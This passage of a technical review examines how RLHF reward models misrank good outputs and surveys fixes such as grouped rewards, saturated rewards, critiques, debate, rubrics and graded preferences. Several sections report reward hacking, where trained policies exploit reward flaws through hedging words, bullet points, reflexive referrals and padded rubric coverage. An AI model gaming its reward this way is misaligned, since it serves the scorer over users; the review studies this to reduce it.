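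When the reward contains error, compression determines where an error of fixed size causes misranking. Suppose r = 11.5 ln q and every score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. For outputs of quality 10 and 15, the reward gap is 4.7, and the reward model puts them in the wrong order about once in 2,000 times. For outputs of quality 85 and 90, the gap is 0.66, and it gets the order wrong 32% of the time. The reversals in the theorem are much worse than this, since a model that is wrong 32% of the time still usually ranks the better output higher.

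The theorem also gives all outputs of equal quality the same reward, so it cannot represent a reward that pays for style.

### Different scores for equal outputs

Developers who worry about flatness want larger score differences among good outputs. *Discretizing Reward Models* describes the opposite problem, that reward models give different scores to equally good answers. One of its examples is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has several events. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who didn't win anything that year, scored slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8.

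The researchers propose two measures. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two outputs scores higher by more than a set tolerance. Specificity is the chance that two equally good outputs have scores within that tolerance. They measured both on the "Ties" category of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has several correct answers. They set the tolerance at a tenth of the prompt's spread in scores. As a remedy, they group outputs whose scores are probably equivalent and give every output in a group the same reward. To estimate how uncertain a score is, they run the reward model four times while randomly switching off 2% of its internal units.

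| Reward model | Discriminative ability, original | Specificity, original | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

The four models nearly always scored correct answers above wrong ones, but they also separated equally good answers more than half the time. The researchers prove that both can happen at once. If quality comes in steps and the reward adds an error of up to half a step in either direction, a better output never scores below a worse one, but two equally good outputs score within a tenth of a step of each other only 19% of the time.

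To see how a policy responds to such differences, they built a reward model with a known flaw. Most of its training pairs compared a response that followed the instructions with one that didn't. The other 10% or 20% compared two equally correct responses and favored the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". A policy trained on the 20% version first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more and more. After 64 steps, it answered a riddle with "I am a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino." Even with 10%, performance eventually declined. Grouping the rewards limited the hedging and preserved task performance. Clipping extreme rewards worked well with 10% but failed badly with 20%.

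The hedging pairs show the same effect as the reward for bullet points. When both responses are correct, quality adds nothing to the reward gap, so any reward for style decides which one training favors. The experiment defines hedging as spurious, but with ordinary votes, a reward model that scores one of two correct answers higher may have learned something that users prefer.

The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using each of the four reward models with two strengths of KL penalty, and tested the policies on three benchmarks. The grouped rewards did better than the original ones by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the researchers count the other 14 as ties. Some of the largest gains came from avoiding a collapse. The starting model scored 47.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems. After training with ArmoRM and the weaker penalty,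 the score fell to 19.1 with the original rewards and 38.0 with the grouped ones. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the policy scored 51.6 with the original rewards but 33.4 with the grouped ones, because one of the three grouped runs failed. The researchers count this result as a tie only because the failed run made the scores vary so much.

All the training used one starting model and one algorithm. The researchers also acknowledge that grouping may slow learning by hiding real differences. The theory assumes that the error is equally large at every level of quality, but if judges are noisier about good outputs, that assumption is likely to fail at the high end of quality.

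A reward model can be both too flat and too sensitive if its scores change too little with quality and too much with other features of the output. Low reward variance can slow training, but *Discretizing Reward Models* points out that the source of the variance also matters, since rewards can vary widely among good outputs without indicating which is better.

### Flattening on purpose

Wang and colleagues deliberately flattened the top of the reward for PaLM 2. They doubt that reward models can reliably rank responses that nearly always beat a good reference. With the flattened reward, policies used two known shortcuts substantially less often. Those trained for helpfulness were less likely to write everything as a list, and those trained for harmlessness were less likely to tell the user to consult a doctor, lawyer or therapist.

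Flattening also stops a very high score on one property from making up for a poor score on another. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while a second beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The two responses have equal totals when the original scores are added. When the flattened scores are added instead, training with a KL coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by 1.8.

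Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off below a fixed limit. Their reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that an output beats one from the starting policy. They used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, the policy trained on the original reward beat the starting model 0.1% of the time after correcting for length. The policy trained on the limited reward won 70.8% of the time, and one trained on the reward that Wang and colleagues recommend won 47.6%. The KL penalty was very weak here, which partly explains the collapse with the original reward. In another test, a stronger penalty also raised the win rate.

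Their calibration results support limiting the reward. The reward model's predicted win rate matched the verdicts of a separate AI judge up to about 80%, which is a score gap of 1.4. Above that, higher scores were less and less informative about quality. But limiting the reward improved the best checkpoint only slightly. Its main benefit was that the policy stayed good for longer, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

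These results are compatible with the worry about compression because the two kinds of flattening affect different things. Weak discrimination by judges shrinks the reward for quality but may leave the reward for style unchanged, whereas a limit on the whole reward shrinks both. The table applies this to r = 11.5 ln q + 0.3s, with a hard prompt where outputs are poor and an easy one where they are good. On each prompt, the worse output has 7 more bullet points. The table uses Wang and colleagues' saturated reward, with plain reference outputs of quality 40 on the hard prompt and 60 on the easy one.

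| | Hard prompt | Easy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the better, plain output | 30 | 90 |
| Quality of the worse output with bullet points | 20 | 80 |
| Reward lead of the better output | 2.6 | −0.7 |
| Odds of the better output multiplied by, original reward, β = 1 | 13.0 | 0.47 |
| Odds of the better output multiplied by, saturated reward, β = 1 | 12.5 | 0.995 |
| Advantage of the better output in a group of two under GRPO, either reward | +1 | −1 |

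On the easy prompt, compression lets the bullet points outweigh ten points of quality, so training on the original reward favors the worse output. Saturation makes this mistake almost harmless, while the hard prompt, where the reward is right, keeps nearly its full effect. The mistake is still there, because saturation never changes which output scores higher, and one bullet point is worth the same amount of quality as before.

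If neither output had bullet points, the original reward would multiply the odds of the better output on the easy prompt by 3.9, and the saturated reward by only 1.03. The policy would then lose almost everything it could have learned. Flattening the reward therefore makes sense when its high scores mostly reflect error, as they did for Fu and colleagues above a predicted win rate of 80%. A steeper reward is better if high scores still track quality, or if it's possible to steepen the reward for quality without also steepening it for style.

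Saturation also protects the policy only if the training algorithm responds to the size of reward gaps. GRPO doesn't, as the last row of the table shows, and it enlarges the gaps that saturation has shrunk. Fu and colleagues found smaller and less consistent benefits with GRPO, but they attribute this to its lack of a critic, a second network in PPO that predicts rewards and can become unstable when they are very large. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on the original reward and ended near 62% on the limited one. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the original reward did slightly better, at 84% compared with 81%.

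## Ways to improve judgments among good outputs

A steeper reward among good outputs is useful only if it rises with quality, and that depends on what judges notice and report. Collecting more comparisons of good outputs, as Bai and colleagues did, gives the reward model more judgments to learn from but doesn't change how much judges notice or report in each comparison. Other methods help judges notice more or record more of what they noticed.

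These methods also test why votes are close. If the 55–45 split over the two courteous emails becomes 80–20 once someone points out the better deadline, many judges had probably missed it.

### Enlarging differences in images

Image compression researchers have a well-developed way to help judges notice more, called boosted triplet comparison. A viewer sees two compressed versions of a picture side by side, each alternating with the original every tenth of a second so that distortions flicker. The researchers also enlarge the pictures twofold and double each pixel's difference from the original. The viewer picks the side that flickers more, or answers "Not sure". *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) tested flicker, enlargement and amplified differences singly and in every combination.

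Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, collected about 440,000 responses to 250 compressed images, made from five originals at ten levels of distortion. Viewers could tell a compressed image from its original 75% of the time at about the fourth level without boosting, and at about the second level with it. Boosting made a difference of half a just-noticeable difference (JND) as visible as a full JND. Under Thurstone's Case V, that raises the share of correct choices from 63% to 75% and lowers the number of votes needed to detect the difference from about 150 to 42.

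In this case, viewers had missed a real difference. But boosted votes exaggerate what people notice in ordinary viewing, so the researchers also ran a smaller set of comparisons without boosting. They fitted a curve, ax + bx², to convert a boosted score x into JNDs for ordinary viewing. Boosted scores were about twice as large as unboosted ones, so the converted scores were about twice as precise as scores from unboosted comparisons. Getting that precision from unboosted votes alone would take about four times as many votes.

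The conversion makes the scores more precise but not steeper, because it shrinks the gaps back to what viewers normally see. This suits pictures, because a distortion nobody can see does no harm in ordinary viewing, but a wrong date in an email does harm even if the reader overlooks it. A developer who wants the reward to reflect such errors should train on the assisted judgments without converting them back.

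The method is demanding. Testolina and colleagues discarded nearly half of the response batches because workers failed too many easy questions. The best conversion also differed for every combination of picture and compression method, so they fitted 25 curves. A text version would probably need separate conversions too, since a note to the judge might magnify a factual error more than a lapse in tone.

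The procedure is now part of an international standard, JPEG AIC-3, which covers images from good quality up to exact copies. *Fine-Grained HDR Image Quality Assessment From Noticeably Distorted to Very High Fidelity* (Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues, 2025) applied it to images with a wide range of brightness. At a distortion of 1 JND, the 95% confidence intervals averaged only 0.27 JND wide.

Automatic measures cannot yet replace these viewers. In *JPEG AIC2026*, Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026) ran 36 measures on 9,618 compressed images and found that the measures disagreed more with one another as the steps between images became smaller. The new images have no human scores yet, so the comparison cannot show which measures are right.

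### Critiques as a counterpart for text

A chatbot's answer has no original to flicker against, so someone or something has to point out the difference between two answers. *DxHF* (2025) presents an interface that does this without favoring either answer. A language model breaks both answers into factual claims, and the interface fades the less relevant ones, as *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains. Judges can select a keyword to see the matching claims from both answers, and then they vote as usual.

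AI critiques may also improve judgments by describing flaws to the judge. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) gives an early hint that knowing the flaw helps. Contractors who compared two critiques of the same code often disagreed about which was better. They agreed significantly more when someone had planted a bug in the code and described it to them. The planted bugs may also have been clearer than the natural flaws in the other code, so the description may not explain the whole increase in agreement.

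In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test at Google DeepMind. People and an AI rater checked whether sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate, and the researchers compared both sets of ratings with reliable labels for 1,918 sentences. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right more often, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%. Using human ratings for those sentences and AI ratings for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

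When the human raters could also see search results and quotations that the AI had found, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. If nothing else changed, the raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences must have risen to about 85%. They could evidently recognize many errors once they had the relevant facts. When they also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

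Because a critique can mislead, another approach is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be defending either statement, left accuracy about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Accuracy after a debate was still only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and participants had to read up to 600 words of argument for each choice.

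Results for AI judges are mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five model pairings, where the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. One independent critique provided most of the benefit, and later rounds of argument added little. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critique to read. These differences plausibly explain when critics help, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

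None of these experiments tested whether critiques help more with good outputs than with poor ones. They all used statements or solutions that are either right or wrong, whereas comparing two good essays often means deciding which has more of some good quality.

Agreement between judges can also rise without any improvement in discrimination. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five annotators labeled passages of text. All five agreed 8% of the time when working alone and 38% when GPT-4's suggested labels were already highlighted. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found a smaller effect in video labeling. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, AI suggestions raised annotators' agreement with one another from 0.62 to 0.67, but raised their agreement with a human consensus only from 0.63 to 0.64.

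Judges who vote more decisively after reading a critique may just be following it, so the change is weak evidence that they had missed something. An experiment could give some judges a true note about the better of two emails, and others an equally confident note that praises the worse email for something it lacks. Judges who use the notes to look more closely should accept the true one and reject the false one. If both notes move votes equally, judges are adopting the critiques' opinions instead of improving their own.

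### Criteria drawn from excellent answers

A rubric can also direct attention to small differences. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 adds more useful criteria to a rubric when it draws them from better answers. The "good" pairs of answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and the "great" pairs came from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most diverse set used answers from 16 leading models.

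They then used each set of rubrics as the reward for training Qwen3-8B-Base, a small model, on general, health and finance prompts. GPT-4.1 compared the trained policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a version of the same model that reasons before answering. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won, along with scores on HealthBench, a medical test graded with criteria that experts wrote.

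| Training | General | Health | Finance | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rubrics | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Criteria from one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Criteria from one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Criteria from four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Criteria from four diverse great pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |
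| Imitating great answers, no rubric | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% | 0.300 |

Great pairs produced better policies than good pairs in all three domains. For general prompts, the difference between one great pair and one good pair is only about one and a half standard errors, but the whole gain from 31.3% to 39.7% is too large to be due to chance. Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers worked better than using the initial rubrics on general and health prompts, so part of the benefit may come from access to a stronger model's answers. The best rubrics still beat imitation in all three domains, by a wide margin in finance.

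GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that a mismatch between two judges' preferences would not confuse the comparison. But the win rates therefore measure how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences, not whether users would be better off, and the first can improve without the second. When the researchers trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on GPT-4.1's votes about health answers, adding votes on great answers raised the policy's win rate from 26.8% to 30.7% but left its HealthBench score unchanged. The rising HealthBench scores in the table are therefore better evidence for the rubrics than the win rates are. Scores on a finance test with expert criteria also rose, from 0.269 to 0.302.

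The results don't fully match the proposed explanation that rubrics help by ranking the best answers more accurately. Rubrics from four diverse pairs gave the best policies, but they agreed with GPT-4.1 on 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, slightly less than the 49.2% for rubrics from four ordinary great pairs. With 1,000 pairs, that difference could be chance. Diversity may help in some other way, perhaps by making the criteria harder to exploit. Policies trained on the initial rubrics or on criteria from a single pair soon peaked and then got worse, while those trained with diverse pairs kept their gains much longer before declining.

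Rubrics also take a lot of work and compute, because each prompt needs its own rubric and a second model has to check every criterion for every answer the policy writes during training. They can reward coverage more than quality. In the medical example, one added criterion gave a point for noting that the illness might affect other nerves. A policy can earn such points by mentioning more things, whether or not the reader needs them.

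No people took part in these experiments, so they can't show whether people had missed the differences. To test this, some doctors could compare pairs of excellent answers and write down what separates them. Other doctors could then judge new pairs with and without those criteria. If the criteria made their choices agree better with a separate measure of quality, such as errors marked by experts, these doctors had been missing real differences.

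### Grades instead of bare votes

Critiques and rubrics change what judges notice. Graded preferences, such as "slightly better" or "much better", let judges record the size of a difference they already see. The table shows four groups of 100 judges comparing answers A and B.

| What the judges think | Votes for A | Grades given to A |
|---|---|---|
| All find A slightly better | 100 | All "slightly better" |
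| All find A much better | 100 | All "much better" |
| All are close to guessing | 55 | Mostly "about the same" |
| 55 strongly prefer A, 45 strongly prefer B | 55 | 55 "much better", 45 "much worse" |

Bare votes can't distinguish the first group from the second, or the third from the fourth. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use the grades by learning where the boundaries between them lie. Their model adds a random error to the gap between two rewards, and the grade depends on which boundaries the sum falls between. If s is the gap and ζ is the lower boundary of a grade that favors A, then

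P(that grade or a higher one) = 1 / (1 + exp(ζ − s))

Suppose "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5. If every judge gives that grade, the best-fitting gap is 1.0, the middle of the range. If judges only pick the better output and all agree, their votes set no upper limit on the gap.

If judges reliably notice a small improvement but consider it slight, their votes alone produce a large reward gap, while grades of how much better the output is produce a small one. Grades can therefore make a reward flatter among good outputs, which is right if users would also consider the improvements slight.

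Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3, which have seven grades. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons, their method predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. When they instead fitted grade boundaries to other kinds of reward models that were already trained, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. So the grades contain information that a reward model can learn, though the predictions are rough.

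It is less clear whether this information improves rankings. On RewardBench, the new method made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley–Terry model, and the average gap in favor of the wrong answer fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Some of that fall may reflect a change of scale, because the method also includes a penalty that keeps the boundaries close to zero, which tends to shrink all the gaps. The method did better than simpler ways of using the grades, such as Llama 2's margins, with some starting models and worse with others.

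In a test of what happens when annotators use the grades inconsistently, shifting every label by one grade hardly changed the average score on RewardBench. This suggests that sloppy annotation may do little harm, but also that the exact grades contribute little to the benchmark result.

A single gap still can't represent the fourth group, whose members have strong but opposite preferences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a model to predict the probability of each rating an answer could receive, so an answer that some people love and others hate can have high probabilities at both ends of the scale. The method can also use labels of good, normal or bad for individual answers, which tie the ratings to an absolute standard. If Zhou and colleagues are right that even graded comparisons reflect only how well people can tell answers apart, these labels could add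 information that comparisons lack.

Three labels are too coarse to help much in comparing the best answers, since a good answer and an excellent one both count as "good". Adding the labels changed average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. Training also pushes every preferred answer towards the highest rating, so two excellent answers may both score near the top of the scale.

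### Response times and agreement

Asking for grades takes extra effort, and people may not know how strong their preferences are. Recording response times adds almost no work, and the times can indicate the size of a difference. In the tilted-bar experiment that Xing reanalyzed, people chose faster when the difference was larger.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of each annotator's own response times, because some people are slower than others at everything. If one annotator takes 1.2 seconds to choose A over B and 2.3 seconds to choose C over D, training makes the reward gap between A and B larger than the gap between C and D. The order of the gaps can also imply preferences between outputs that nobody compared. If people strongly prefer X to Z and only weakly prefer X to Y, then Y should beat Z.

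In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. It did not work on real judgments of text from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. Their response times were a poor guide to strength of preference. The researchers suggest this is because the workers also had to rate several qualities and explain their choices, which added to the recorded times. Reading time might cause a similar problem, since a judge may be slow because the answers are long. A fairer test would record only the time between finishing reading and choosing, but MultiPref doesn't include that data.

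Agreement among annotators was more useful than the preference strengths they stated themselves. MultiPref has four judgments of each pair, and treating unanimous preferences as stronger than divided ones raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points. Using the stated strengths ("slight" or "clear") raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. The agreement method also matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs, but the reduction in labeling is less favorable for a developer who would otherwise collect one vote per pair, because the method needs several.

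All these signals depend on the judge having noticed the difference. A dead link won't speed up anyone's choice if nobody clicks it, and a false claim won't lead four annotators to agree on the answer without it if they all miss it. Agreement and response times alone would therefore reproduce weak discrimination among good outputs, perhaps more precisely than votes do. They would be more useful combined with a critique, since a judge who checks a real flaw and then chooses quickly gives evidence of which output is better and by how much.

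*ResponseRank* also discards ties, which may be the most common honest verdict when people compare excellent answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that future versions could treat a tie as a sign that the difference between two answers is small.
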